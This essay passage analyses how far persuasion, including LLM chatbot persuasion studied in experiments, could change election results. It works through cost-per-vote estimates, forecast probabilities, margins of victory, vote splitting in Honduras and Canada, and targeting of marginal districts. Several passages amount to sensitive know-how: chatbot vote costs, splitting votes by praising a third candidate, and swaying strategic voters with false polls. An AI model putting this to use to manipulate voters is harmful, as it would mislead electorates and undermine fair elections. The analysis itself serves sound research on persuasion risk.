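*Will a Five-Minute Discussion Change Your Mind?* (Pons 2018) describes a much larger field experiment, which tested persuasion in both rounds of the 2012 French presidential election. Some 80,000 volunteers for François Hollande's campaign knocked on five million doors. Pons randomly chose which precincts they should visit and compared the official results, so the findings don't depend on what people say about their votes.

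J-PAL's *The Impact of Personal Conversations on Voter Behavior in France*, a summary by a network of researchers who run randomized trials, reports that the volunteers followed their list of places to canvass in only 791 of 3,260 territories. In those 791, which had about 5 million voters, canvassing raised Hollande's share by 3.2 percentage points in the first round and 2.8 in the second, but had no effect on turnout. Across all 3,260 territories, Pons found no significant effect on any outcome.

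These two results are compatible. Where volunteers ignored the list, the precincts assigned visits may have received only a few more than the others, and comparing them would miss even a large effect. Within the 791 territories, precincts were still chosen at random, so the comparison there is fair. But local organisers who follow a list may also run better campaigns, so the same visits might have achieved less elsewhere.

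That matters for the study's best-known claim, that canvassing accounted for a quarter of Hollande's winning margin. The claim applies the measured effect to every door volunteers knocked on, including those in territories that didn't follow the list. Hollande won the runoff with 51.6%, a lead of 3.2 points, so a quarter of his margin is 0.8 points. If those votes came from Sarkozy, the net shift was about 0.4 points nationwide.

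The French effects are much larger than those in American general elections, where Kalla and Broockman found that personal contact late in the campaign had an average effect of about half a point, indistinguishable from zero. The French results show that ordinary campaigning can move votes in a presidential election, even when voters already know the opponent as well as they knew Nicolas Sarkozy, the sitting president. The results don't support the idea that a runoff makes voters easier to persuade, because the effect was slightly smaller in the second round than in the first.

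The French results also raise a problem for one version of the party explanation. If multiparty politics helps persuasion because voters can move between similar parties, Hollande, a Socialist, should have gained mostly from other candidates of the left and centre. J-PAL reports no detectable losses for those candidates. Almost all of his gain came from Sarkozy and a smaller right-wing candidate, whose combined share fell by 3.1 points. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Pons attributed the effect to undecided people who were going to vote anyway and chose Hollande instead of Sarkozy. Hollande may have gained because these voters had no firm loyalty, rather than because they had a similar party to move to.

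Novelty may also be part of the explanation. Door-to-door canvassing was rare in France before 2012, and J-PAL notes that parties on both sides took it up afterwards. A visit may persuade fewer people once every campaign canvasses. But in the first round of the parliamentary elections a month later, the Socialists were still 0.9 points ahead of where they would have been without the visits in the precincts canvassers had visited, and they were 0.4 points ahead in the 2014 European election.

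### Voters who decide late

A campaign can persuade more voters when more of them are still making up their minds. Le Pennec and Pons (2023), in *How Do Campaigns Shape Vote Choice?*, used surveys of the same people before and after 62 elections in ten countries between 1952 and 2017. They checked whether each person's vote matched the intention they had stated before the election. It did for 71% of people first interviewed 60 days before the election and 88% of those interviewed the day before.

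The 17-point difference is the lower estimate of the share of voters who decide in the last two months. The upper estimate, 29%, also counts the 12% who on the last day still hadn't stated an intention that matched the vote they later reported. Some of them did decide at the last minute, but others may have misreported how they voted.

American campaigns spend far more per person than those elsewhere, yet the share of voters with a settled choice rose about two-thirds more slowly in the United States than in the other nine countries. It rose faster in swing states than in the rest of the country, but still more slowly than abroad. Le Pennec and Pons suggest this is because party attachments are stronger in a two-party system. Consistent with this, strong party supporters across the ten countries began with more settled choices and changed less. Younger voters and those without a degree, who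 tend to know less about politics, changed more. Long primary campaigns may also lead Americans to decide earlier.

The survey evidence can't show how well any particular message works. Le Pennec and Pons found that 56 televised debates had no effect on whether people settled on a choice, even though debates reach more voters than any other campaign event. Many late changes in vote choice cancel out. Over the last two months, the gap between the parties' predicted and final vote shares shrank by about 5 points, from 8 to 3.2, while the share of people with a settled choice rose by 17 points.

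The voting rule itself seems to matter less than the number of parties. Canada and Britain elect their parliaments by plurality, as the United States does, but they have more than two significant parties, and their voters decide later than Americans do. Le Pennec and Pons found no significant difference between plurality and proportional elections once they allowed for the difference between the United States and other countries. Plurality rule may still have an indirect effect, because it is part of the reason the United States has only two main parties.

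## From one conversation to a changed result

Estimating the chance that persuasive conversations change who wins an election takes two calculations. The first converts the effect on the people who had the conversations into a net vote shift across the whole electorate. The second converts that shift into a chance of changing the result, which depends on how close the election is likely to be.

### The net vote shift

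The first calculation is a multiplication followed by a subtraction:

net vote shift = reach × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts until voting − opposing persuasion

Suppose a tenth of Canadian voters had talked to the pro-Carney chatbot in Lin and colleagues' experiment. Among participants who talked to it, stated support for Carney rose by 5.0 points. In the American follow-up, roughly a third of the effect on candidate preferences remained. If the same fraction had lasted until the Canadian election, and nobody had argued the other side, Carney's share of the vote would have risen by 10% × 5.0 × 1/3, or 0.17 points.

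In the experiments described earlier, about 40% of the persuasive effect remained after a month and about 15% after five to ten months. A conversation shortly before the vote should therefore have several times as much effect on it as the same conversation in the spring, although voters in American general elections were also harder to persuade close to election day.

The estimates of reach and effect have to cover the same group of people. Velez and colleagues found a 1-point effect for covert persuasion, averaged over users that included those who never encountered the message. That effect should therefore be multiplied by the share of voters who use the chatbot, not by the smaller share who encountered the message.

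Opposing persuasion is the term with the least evidence. Two campaigns with equally good chatbots may not cancel each other out. In Chen and colleagues' second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised support for two policies by 26.2 points among people who had opposed them, but lowered it by only 11.8 points among people who had supported them. The other three models showed the same imbalance. If both sides had reached equal numbers of their opponents, the side arguing for the policies would have come out ahead. Both policies were liberal, so the models may have argued better for liberal positions, or the conservatives may have been easier to persuade.

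### What a vote costs

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* gives values for most of the formula's terms and estimates the cost per vote. In its first experiment, 5,198 people talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, watched a three-minute video of a teacher, or watched something unrelated. The chatbot and the teacher both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college fees. Each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and the effect had fallen to about 5 points five weeks later.

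The researchers then looked at the cost of recruiting people for such a conversation. Advertisements on Meta cost $3.68 per conversation, including 5 cents to run the model. Offering people $1 to take part cut this to $2.64, and recruiting them through Prolific cost $2.39. With a lasting effect of 5 points, 20 conversations produce one extra supporter, so a vote costs $74, $53 or $48, depending on the recruitment method. For the video, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per 1,000 showings as an unskippable YouTube advertisement and estimated a cost of $100 per vote.

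They also estimated how many votes each method could produce:

| | Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 payment | Video, shown on YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| People shown the advertisement | 130 million | 42 million |
| People who received the argument | 1.1 million | 42 million |
| Effect in the survey after five weeks | 5 points | 5 points |
| Share of that effect assumed to survive outside a survey | 100% | 1% |
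| Votes gained | 57,000 | 21,000 |

The 130 million are about half of American adults. The number of conversations comes from a small test in which 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Under these assumptions, an advertisement shown to 1,000 people gains 0.44 votes if it invites them to chat and 0.5 if it contains the argument itself.

The price comparison depends mostly on how much of the effect is assumed to remain outside a survey. The researchers asked 12 experts how much of the video's effect would remain if it ran as an ordinary YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, with a range from 1% to 60%. They used the lowest answer, 1%, because campaigns often have minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median answer, the video would cost about $7 per vote. Advertising becomes cheaper than any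 of the chatbot methods if it keeps just over 2% of its survey effect.

The assumed price of advertising is also high. It came from political practitioners describing the 2024 campaign, while Google's own figures were $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 showings. But the result doesn't obviously make advertising look worse than it is. The earlier television estimate of 6 votes per $1,000 works out at $167 per vote, and the three-minute video was much longer than a normal campaign advertisement.

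For the chatbot, by contrast, the researchers kept the full survey effect. They acknowledge that this could be too generous, because people from Prolific engaged more with the chatbot than those from Meta. If conversations also kept only 14% of their effect, a vote would cost roughly $340 to $530. People may also have responded to the advertisements partly because a university was running them, so the estimate of 1.1 million conversations may be too high. The "votes" are people who support an immigration policy five weeks after discussing it, which is a reasonable stand-in for a vote on a ballot measure but a poor one for a choice between two well-known candidates.

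According to Hedrih's *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (2026), the later journal version of this work gives almost the same prices, $48 to $75 per vote for chatbots. But the models have changed since the original experiments, in which the chatbots were no more persuasive than the videos, even after the researchers switched to a newer model and to ordinary campaign advertisements. In Chen and colleagues' later comparison on the same immigration policy, the chatbots' average effect was 20.3 points and the advertisement's was 13.5. If the larger effect fades at the same rate as the old one, about 8 points would remain after five weeks, and the price per vote would fall to between $31 and $47.

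Nobody has tested that, because the newer experiments measured opinions only immediately after the conversation. The newer chatbots also wrote a median of 614 words per conversation, compared with 258 in the first experiment, and people who arrive from an advertisement may not read that much. More than 99% of the people who saw the advertisement never had a real conversation, and a more persuasive model would not reach them.

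### The chance of changing the result

A switch between the top two candidates moves the margin by two votes, as in the invented electorate, and a vote gained from elsewhere moves it by one. Even if every vote gained had moved the margin by two, the Meta campaign might not have changed the first round in Peru. About 16.7 million people cast valid votes there. If all of them had seen the advertisement and responded as Americans did, the campaign would have gained about 7,400 votes. Taking all of those votes from the second-place candidate would have narrowed the gap by 14,800, but the gap was 21,210.

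Before an election, nobody knows the margin. A forecast gives a range of possible margins, some more likely than others, and persuasion changes the result only if the candidate would otherwise have lost by less than the persuasion adds. For a small movement, the chance of that is approximately:

chance of changing the result = movement in the margin × probability density of the margin at zero

The density at zero is the forecast probability per point of margin around a tie. If the forecast is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on a margin of *m* points with a standard deviation of *s* points, the density at zero is e^(−m²/2s²) ÷ (s√(2π)).

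Suppose forecasters expect a tied race, with a standard deviation of 6 points in the margin. The probability density at a tie is then 6.65% per point of margin. Persuading 0.1% of voters to switch from one of the top two candidates to the other moves the margin by 0.2 points, which raises the second candidate's chance of winning by 0.2 × 6.65%, or about 1.3 percentage points, from 50% to 51.3%. If that candidate is instead expected to lose by 6 points, the density at a tie is about 40% lower, and the same switch adds about 0.8 percentage points, raising the chance of winning from 15.9% to 16.7%.

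The next table gives the percentage points that switching 0.1% of voters adds to the chance of winning, for forecasts of different precision.

| Forecast margin | Standard deviation of 4 points | 6 points | 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| 6 points | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 12 points | 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The outer columns are based on *Estimating the Probability of Events That Have Never Occurred* (Gelman, King and Boscardin, 1998). Gelman and his colleagues found it hard to imagine a forecast of a real election with a standard error below 2% of the vote. That is 4 points of margin, since one candidate's gain is the other's loss, so switching 0.1% of voters could add at most about 2 percentage points to a candidate's chance of winning. Their own forecast of the 1992 national popular vote, made with information from before the main campaign, had a standard deviation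 of 5.6% of the vote, or about 11 points of margin. As forecasts become more precise, the same switch adds more in a race that looks level and eventually adds less in one that doesn't.

If the Meta campaign reached a whole electorate at the American response rate, it would gain 0.044% of the vote. In the level race with a standard deviation of 6 points, that would raise the chance of winning by about 0.6 percentage points if all the votes came from the main rival, and by about 0.3 points if none did.

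Gelman and his co-authors did the same calculation for the smallest possible shift, estimating the chance that a single vote decides an election. For 1992, with about 92 million voters, they estimated the chance of a tied popular vote at 1 in 13.3 million. An extra vote can turn a tie into a win or a one-vote loss into a tie, so it raises the chance of winning by half that amount.

American presidents are elected state by state, so one vote changes the result only if the voter's state is otherwise tied and its electoral votes decide the election. In *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009) multiplied the probabilities of these two conditions for the 2008 election. They estimated a chance of about 1 in 10 million for voters in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and 1 in 60 million for the average American voter. Per voter persuaded,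 a campaign in those four states would have been about six times as likely to change the result as one that persuaded people at random across the country.

The forecast's uncertainty has to match how far real forecasts miss. Many older theoretical models treated each voter as an independent coin toss. In a state with 160,000 voters, that gives the margin a standard deviation of only a quarter of a percentage point, while Gelman and colleagues found that real state forecasts missed by several points. Real voters respond to the same news and economy, so their votes move together and the range of possible results is much wider. In the coin-toss model, switching 0.1% of voters would add 29 percentage points to the chance of winning an even race and almost nothing in a race with a 6-point gap.

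Past results support the idea that margins near a tie are all about equally likely. Of 20,597 elections to the US House of Representatives from 1900 to 1992, 49 were decided by fewer than 100 votes, 293 by fewer than 500 and 585 by fewer than 1,000. Raising the limit tenfold, from 100 votes to 1,000, therefore takes in about twelve times as many elections. Each voter who switches to the runner-up changes the margin by two votes, so persuading 500 voters to switch in every district would have changed at most 585 results, or 2.8%. Helping the same party everywhere would have changed fewer, because that party had already won some of the close elections.

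The formula works only for small shifts in the margin. If 5% of voters switched in the level race, the margin would move by 10 points, and the formula would raise the chance of winning by 66 percentage points, from 50% to an impossible 116%. The full normal distribution gives an increase of 45 percentage points.

People who distrust forecasting models can use a weaker result by the philosopher Toby Ord, described in Gelman's *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024). It requires only the underdog's chance of winning and the assumption that the probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. If the peak is on the favourite's side, then among the results in which the underdog wins, the probability per point of margin is highest at a tie. The value at a tie must therefore be at least the average over those results. For an underdog with a 16% chance, that average is 0.16% per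 point, so switching 0.1% of voters to the underdog adds at least 0.03 percentage points to that chance, compared with 0.8 in the normal forecast. Ord's figure is lower because it covers even the case in which the underdog is as likely to win every vote as to win by one.

A handful of votes can affect who wins, despite the common objection that a very close result leads to a recount. In Minnesota's 2008 Senate election, according to a reader's comment on Gelman's post, the first count put Norm Coleman 215 votes ahead and the recount put Al Franken 225 ahead. Recounts and court cases make the cutoff uncertain, but each extra vote still improves a candidate's chance of surviving them, so the chance of changing the result is spread over a few hundred votes instead of concentrated on one.

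### Close results in hindsight

If an election ended with a margin of 0.1 points, switching 0.1% of voters to the loser would certainly have changed the winner. But if the forecast before the election had the two candidates level, with a standard deviation of 6 points on the margin, the same switch had a 1.3% chance of changing the winner. In 1,000 such races, it would change about 13 results. Those 13 would look like proof that tiny effects decide elections, since few people would consider the 987 races where the switch made no difference to who won.

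An even forecast doesn't mean the result will be close. In the level race above, the chance of a final margin below one point is only 13%. *No, an election forecast that's 50-50 is not giving up* (2025) makes this point about the 2024 American presidential election. Forecasters gave Trump and Harris similar chances, with a lot of uncertainty about the electoral vote, and Trump won every swing state. The popular vote was still close, with a margin under 2 points, and a swing of 2 points would also have changed the electoral college result.

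Even when the result isn't close, whether persuasion was worthwhile depends on the information available when somebody had to decide whether to act. If the level race ends 8 points apart, the switch changed nothing, but beforehand it had a 1.3% chance of changing the result. Gelman and colleagues point out that the best use of a campaign's resources changes as forecasts change, so a campaign that can wait has an advantage over one that has to commit its money early.

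It is also hard to tell afterwards what caused a close result. The 2026 essay *Why so much election analysis is basically useless* lists several things that could each have changed the outcome in 2024, including a different timetable for choosing the nominee, a smaller fall in turnout among core Democrats, and a few thousand more persuadable voters choosing the Democrats. When any one of these would have been enough, the result can't show which mattered most. If an AI system had moved 0.1% of the vote in a closer election, it would have changed the winner, but so would the weather or a bad advertisement. Measuring the AI's effect would require separate evidence, such as a randomized experiment.

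### The fewest ballots that change the winner

Once officials have counted the ballots, the forecast no longer matters. The relevant number is then the fewest voters who must switch to change the result, as in the table for the invented electorate. Computer scientists call this number the margin of victory, and *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling* (2015) treats it as a measure of how robust a result is. Under plurality rule, Right led by 236 votes, so the margin of victory was 119 voters.

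Some versions of the margin of victory count added and deleted ballots as well as changed ones. Blom, Stuckey and Teague (2017) do this in *Towards Computing the Margin of Victory in STV Elections*, for elections that fill several seats from ranked ballots. They wanted to know how much to spend on checking a count, and whether lost ballots could have affected it. But changing, adding and deleting a ballot also correspond to persuading a voter to switch, a supporter to vote and an opponent to stay at home. An earlier variant by Blom and colleagues allows only additions, which suits a campaign that only raises turnout. Such a campaign would need 237 new voters for Left to overtake Right.

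The measure depends only on whether the winner loses, regardless of who wins instead. *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate A Voting System?* (2012) shows that it is equivalent to a problem called destructive bribery, in which somebody pays voters to defeat one candidate. Electing a particular candidate can be much harder. Under the two-round rule, three switches were enough to stop Right, but electing Left would take 113.

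Persuasion will usually need to move more voters than the margin of victory, which is the number needed if exactly the right ballots change. Suppose 119 voters in the plurality election switch to Left from the other three parties, in proportion to each party's size. Only about 75 come from Right, which still wins by about 42 votes. Left would need 146 switches of this kind to win. A campaign that moves fewer voters than the margin of victory can't have changed the result, but one that moves more may not have changed it either.

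Under some voting rules, it is impractical in large elections to calculate the exact margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that would have to change to alter the result. *Resolving the Complexity of Some Fundamental Problems in Computational Social Choice* (2017) shows that a random sample of ballots can give an estimate in these cases, but detecting small effects takes a large sample. In an evenly split race between two candidates, estimating the margin to within 0.1% of the electorate, with 95% confidence, takes about 960,000 ballots. A campaign can't learn from an ordinary poll of a few thousand people whether switching 0.1% of voters would change the result.

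## Plurality elections with many candidates and many districts

Honduras elects its president by plurality in a single round. In November 2025, according to the electoral council's figures published in Confidencial, Nasry Asfura of the National Party won 1,479,822 votes, Salvador Nasralla of the Liberal Party 1,452,796, and Rixi Moncada of Libre, the governing party, 705,428. Two minor candidates shared the remaining 1%. Asfura became president with 40.3% of the vote and a lead of 27,026 votes, or about 0.7 points.

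### Vote splitting

Vote splitting happens when candidates compete for the same supporters and another candidate wins as a result. Honduras may be an example. In 2021 Nasralla ran for vice-president on the ticket of Libre's Xiomara Castro, who beat Asfura by 51.1% to 36.9%. In 2025 Nasralla ran against Libre's candidate, Moncada, and Asfura won with a vote share only 3.3 points higher than in 2021. Nasralla would have won if 4% of Moncada's voters had voted for him instead, though the totals don't show how many of them preferred him to Asfura.

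The effect of a changed vote depends on both where it comes from and where it goes:

| A voter moves from | Change in Asfura's lead | Voters needed to elect Nasralla |
|---|---|---|
| Asfura to Nasralla | −2 | 13,514 |
| Asfura to Moncada, or to not voting | −1 | 27,027 |
| Moncada to Nasralla | −1 | 27,027 |
| Nasralla to Moncada | +1 | Makes Nasralla's defeat larger |

Nasralla would have won if 20,000 of Asfura's supporters had switched to him, but not if they had stayed at home.

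The last row of the table shows that someone could have helped Asfura, a conservative, without mentioning him, by praising the left-wing Moncada to Nasralla's supporters. Lin and colleagues' chatbots promoted only the two leading candidates, so their experiments don't show how well AI would do this.

Other factors could also have moved 13,514 votes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reports that Donald Trump endorsed Asfura days before the vote and said Asfura was the only Honduran candidate the US administration would work with. We can't tell from the result whether the endorsement was decisive. Nasralla alleged fraud and demanded a full recount, and one of the electoral council's three principal members opposed the declaration of the result. The EU Election Observation Mission (2025) urged the parties to take their disputes to the country's electoral tribunal.

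Winning votes for one candidate can elect another. In the Canadian district of Kitchener Centre in 2025, the Conservative won 20,234 votes, the Green incumbent 19,859 and the Liberal 17,292, according to Elections Canada's *forty-fifth general election 2025*. If 376 Conservative voters had switched to the Liberal, the Green would have won and the Liberal would still have finished third. The Green would also have won if 376 Liberal voters, about 2% of the Liberal total, had switched to the Greens.

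Party primaries, where persuasion seems to work better than in general elections, often have several serious candidates too. In Pennsylvania's 2022 Republican primary for the US Senate, Mehmet Oz beat David McCormick by 951 votes out of about 1.35 million. Each had 31%, and Kathy Barnette came third with 25%. McCormick would have won if about one in 350 of Barnette's voters had chosen him instead.

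Even a weak campaign could have closed that gap. The chatbot campaign on Meta described earlier would gain an estimated 0.044% of the vote if it reached a whole electorate, or about 590 votes in this primary. McCormick would have won if he had gained all of those votes from Oz supporters, but not if he had gained them from Barnette supporters or people who would otherwise have stayed home.

### Whether more candidates make closer results

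In a simple model where each candidate's support is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, results get closer as the number of candidates grows. The table gives the average gap between the top two candidates in standard deviations, then in percentage points, assuming one standard deviation is 10 points. The last column gives the chance that the gap is less than one point.

| Candidates | Average gap, in standard deviations | Average gap, in points | Chance of a gap below 1 point |
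|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 11.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.67 | 6.7 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 5.4 | 15% |

The top two candidates are likely to be closer together in a race with ten candidates than in a race with two, because with ten they both come from the upper end of the field, while with two the runner-up is also the weakest candidate. Vote shares have to add up to 100%, but raising or lowering every share in the model by the same amount can ensure this without changing the gaps. In a real race with ten candidates, the average share would be 10%, so the spread would probably be smaller than 10 points and the gaps smaller still.

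The model's main weakness is that it assumes every candidate has the same prospects. If eight unknown candidates join a race between two major parties, the gap between the leaders may hardly change. Honduras's own presidential elections don't follow the model's pattern. The table leaves out the 2009 election, which followed a coup.

| Election | Candidates with at least 5% | Winner's share | Gap between first and second |
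|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 2 | 52.2% | 8.0 points |
| 2005 | 2 | 49.9% | 3.7 points |
| 2013 | 4 | 36.9% | 8.1 points |
| 2017 | 3 | 43.0% | 1.5 points |
| 2021 | 3 | 51.1% | 14.2 points |
| 2025 | 3 | 40.3% | 0.7 points |

The closest and the most one-sided elections both had three serious candidates. The four-way race of 2013 had almost the same gap as the two-way race of 2001.

Six elections are too few to test the model, but Canada's 2025 results allow a larger comparison. In the four Atlantic provinces, most contests were between the Liberals and the Conservatives, and the third-placed candidate won more than 10% of the vote in only two of the 32 districts. In Quebec, where the Bloc Québécois also competes, the third-placed candidate did so in 70 of 78. Quebec did not have the higher share of close contests that would be expected if larger fields made results closer. The gap between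 first and second was below 2 points in three of the 32 Atlantic districts (9%) and four of the 78 in Quebec (5%), and below 10 points in 28% and 24% respectively.

There's no sign here that a third serious party brings the top two closer together, though few districts in either region are very close and the two regions differ in other ways. Extra candidates do change which votes matter, because a third party's supporters can decide the winner.

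### Strategic voting

The model fails partly because voters respond to the candidates' chances. Strategic voting means supporting a less preferred candidate who has a better chance of winning. In *Political Parties* (1951), the political scientist Maurice Duverger argued that plurality rule tends to produce two-party systems, partly because voters don't want to waste their votes on a third party.

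Strategic voting can make a contest closer or less close. Suppose that out of 100 voters, 48 support Right, 26 support Red and 26 support Green. Red and Green are similar, and all 52 of their supporters prefer either party to Right. If everyone expects Green to finish third, Green's supporters have a reason to switch to Red, and Red wins by 52 to 48. If nobody can tell whether Red or Green is stronger, neither group has a clear reason to switch, and Right wins with 48 votes to 26 for each of the others.

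Roger Myerson and Robert Weber's *A Theory of Voting Equilibria* (1993) shows how such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Voters think about which candidates might tie for first place, because their own vote could change the winner only in that case. If they expect a contest between Right and Red, they vote in a way that produces one, but they could just as easily settle on Green. The same preferences can therefore produce three different winners, depending on what voters expect.

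These outcomes also differ in how much persuasion it takes to change the winner. When Red leads Right by 52 to 48, three voters switching from Red to Right are enough. When Right has 48 votes and Red and Green have 26 each, it takes 12 voters switching from Right to the same rival. Persuasion can also defeat Right by convincing Green's supporters that Red has the better chance. If 23 of them switch to Red, Red wins by 49 to 48, even though nobody has changed their opinion of any party.

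A false poll or a misleading answer about who is ahead could therefore change votes without changing anybody's preferences. The AI experiments described earlier mostly tested arguments about policies and candidates, so they show little about how easily a chatbot could change people's beliefs about who can win, or how many votes that would change.

Strategic voting is often incomplete. Gary Cox, in *Making Votes Count* (1997), explains why a trailing candidate may keep supporters. Some people care much more about backing their favourite than about which other candidate wins. Others don't know who is third, or feel sure of the result. Cox also suggests checking for strategic voting by comparing the vote shares of the second- and third-placed candidates. The third-placed share should be much smaller if voters have abandoned that candidate, but similar if they couldn't tell which of the two to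 abandon.

Kitchener Centre looks more like the second case, because the Green candidate had 33.6% of the vote and the Liberal had 29.3%. Nationally, the 2025 Canadian election looked more like the first. *2025 Canadian federal election* reports that the Liberals and Conservatives together won over 85% of the vote, their highest combined share since 1958, while every other party lost ground. Some former NDP voters may have switched to the Liberals to keep the Conservatives out, and others may have come to prefer the Liberals, but vote totals alone can't distinguish these motives.

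### Turning votes into seats

Most legislatures elected by plurality have one member for each district, so the number of seats a party wins depends on where its supporters live. The Hill Times reports that in Canada's 2025 election, the Bloc Québécois and the NDP each won 6.3% of the national vote. The Bloc, which runs only in Quebec, won 22 seats, while the NDP won seven. If some NDP voters had lived in different places, the party could have won many more seats with the same total vote.

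For the two largest parties, a small change in votes usually brings a larger change in seats. An old rule of thumb called the cube law estimates how much larger:

ratio of the two parties' seats = (ratio of their votes)³

A party that leads by 52% to 48% has 1.083 times as many votes as its rival. Cubing that ratio gives 1.27 times as many seats, or 56% of the total. Near an even split, each extra point of the vote adds about three points of seats. This would happen if the leading party's vote share across districts followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of about 13 points. About 3% of districts would then fall within any one-point range close to 50%, and a one-point shift would change who wins them.

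When more districts are safe, a change in votes shifts fewer seats. *Democrats win biggest midterm vote share since Watergate* (King, 2026) reported provisional figures for the US House election of November 2026, with 56.1% for the Democrats and 42.4% for the Republicans. The Democrats therefore had 57% of the two-party vote, for which the cube law predicts 70% of the seats. *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 258 seats* (ABC News, 2026) reported 258 seats for the Democrats and 173 for the Republicans, with four undecided, so the Democrats had won 60% of the decided seats.

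Redistricting may explain part of the shortfall. Rakich (2026), in *Mid-decade redistricting was supposed to help Republicans. Did it actually backfire?*, concludes that Republicans won more seats than they would have without the new maps. The maps helped them in Texas and Florida but may have backfired in North Carolina.

The Democrats had 258 seats, 40 more than a majority requires. Persuasion would have had to change the result in 41 districts to deny them a majority. In Minnesota's first district, 322 votes separated the top two candidates. Persuasion there could have changed who represented the district, but not which party controlled the House.

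### Marginal districts in Canada

A marginal district is one where a small shift in votes would change the winner. Quebec and the Atlantic provinces together elected 110 of Canada's 343 members of parliament in 2025. In 82 of those districts the winner led by more than 10 points, so the same candidate would have won even if 5% of voters had switched from the winner to the runner-up. Only a few of the other 28 districts were marginal.

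The table shows how many of the 110 seats would have changed hands if the same percentage of voters had switched in every district. The second column assumes these voters switched from the winner to the runner-up, whichever parties those were. This counts the marginal seats but doesn't represent a realistic campaign, because no single party gains from all the changes. The other columns assume voters switched only between the two largest parties.

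| Voters who switch | Winner to runner-up | Conservative to Liberal | Liberal to Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 7 | 5 | 1 |

The two closest seats were Terrebonne in Quebec, which the Liberals won from the Bloc by a single vote, and Terra Nova—The Peninsulas in Newfoundland, where the Conservatives beat the Liberals by 12. A 0.1% switch from the Conservatives to the Liberals would have changed the result in Terra Nova. A 0.5% switch would have changed no other seat, but it would have cut the Conservative lead in Miramichi—Grand Lake, in New Brunswick, to two votes.

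If 1% of voters in each district had switched from the Conservatives to the Liberals, five seats would have changed hands. The Liberals would have gained three from the Conservatives and one from the Bloc. The Conservatives would have lost the fifth, Montmorency—Charlevoix, to the Bloc, because they led the Bloc there by only 524 votes and the Liberals were well behind.

The same shift in the other direction would have changed only one seat, Terrebonne, where the Liberals would have lost votes to the Conservatives and the Bloc would have won. The Conservatives had no close second places behind the Liberals in these provinces, so a few more votes would have been much less useful to them there. They did have close second places in Ontario, where the Liberals beat them by 21 votes in Milton East—Halton Hills South.

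Lin and colleagues' Canadian experiment measured votes for the Liberals and Conservatives across the whole country. Even if its effects carried over to a real campaign, the national average wouldn't show how many seats would change. To estimate that, one would also need to know which parties were close in each district and where the persuaded voters lived.

### When a few seats decide who governs

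A majority required 172 seats, according to Global News' *Canada election*, and the Liberals fell three short with 169. According to The Hill Times, they lost Nunavut to the NDP by 42 votes, and their two other narrowest defeats were in Terra Nova and Windsor—Tecumseh—Lakeshore. The official lead in Terra Nova was 12 votes, and the Conservatives held the Windsor seat by four votes after a recount, according to CHCH's *Canada Election 2025*.

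Mark Carney's Liberals would have won a majority if 32 of roughly 19.5 million voters had switched to them from the winning candidate in their district: 22 in Nunavut, seven in Terra Nova and three in Windsor. Without a majority, Carney needed votes from other parties to pass a budget. The Liberals still formed the government, so those 32 votes would have given them more power but not changed which party governed.

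A campaign would have had to persuade far more than 32 people, because nobody could have identified those three districts in advance. Recounts changed the winner in Terrebonne and Terra Nova, so the outcome depended on how officials interpreted individual ballots as well as on how people voted.

Having many districts makes it likely that a few votes will decide some seat, but most such seats don't decide who governs. For example, if one Liberal voter in Terrebonne had chosen the Bloc, the district would have had a different member of parliament, and the Liberals would have had 168 seats instead of 169. Either way, they would have been short of a majority.

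A campaign can still gain a lot by concentrating on marginal districts. Suppose it can persuade 11,000 people to switch from a rival party, spread evenly across 20 districts with about 55,000 voters each. That is 1% of the vote in each district, which moves the margin by 2 points. If forecasters expected a tie in each district, with a standard deviation of 6 points in the margin, the switch would raise the party's chance of winning each seat from 50% to about 63%. On average, the party would gain 2.6 seats.

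If the campaign instead spread the same 11,000 switches evenly over all 343 districts, it would move less than 0.06% of the vote in each. In Quebec and the Atlantic provinces, about 6% of seats would have changed hands if 1% of voters had switched from the winner to the runner-up. A 1% shift towards one party would usually change about half of those, or 3% of seats. If close seats were as common everywhere else, the campaign would gain about 0.6 of a seat. Concentrating on 20 districts would therefore gain about four times as many seats.

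Two things could reduce this advantage. A chatbot campaign that gets few responses might run out of persuadable people in the right districts. Opponents are also likely to concentrate on those districts, where voters may already have heard most of the arguments.

### The Electoral College

Americans elect their president through the Electoral College, where a candidate needs 270 of the 538 electors to win. Forty-eight states and Washington, DC, give all their electors to the candidate with the most votes there. Maine and Nebraska give some of theirs to the winner in each congressional district.

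The national popular vote can therefore be a poor guide to how close an election was. Joe Biden won it by about 7 million votes in 2020, or 4.5 points, but carried Arizona by only 10,457 votes, Georgia by 11,779 and Wisconsin by 20,682. If 21,461 Biden voters in those three states had chosen Trump, each candidate would have had 269 electors. The House of Representatives would then have chosen the president, with each state's delegation casting one vote, and Republicans controlled most delegations.

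In 2024 Trump's national lead over Kamala Harris was much smaller, at about 1.5 points, but changing the result would have taken more votes. Harris would have won if about 115,000 Trump voters in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin had switched to her. That is more than five times as many as in 2020, but still less than 0.1% of voters nationwide.

If a campaign had persuaded voters evenly across the country in 2020, about 0.31% of them would have had to switch from Biden to Trump to flip Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin. That is roughly half a million people, or 23 times as many as in those three states alone. But a campaign has to choose its states before it knows the results, and in Gelman and colleagues' forecasts for 2008, the advantage of targeting states was only about sixfold.

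## Runoffs and ranked ballots

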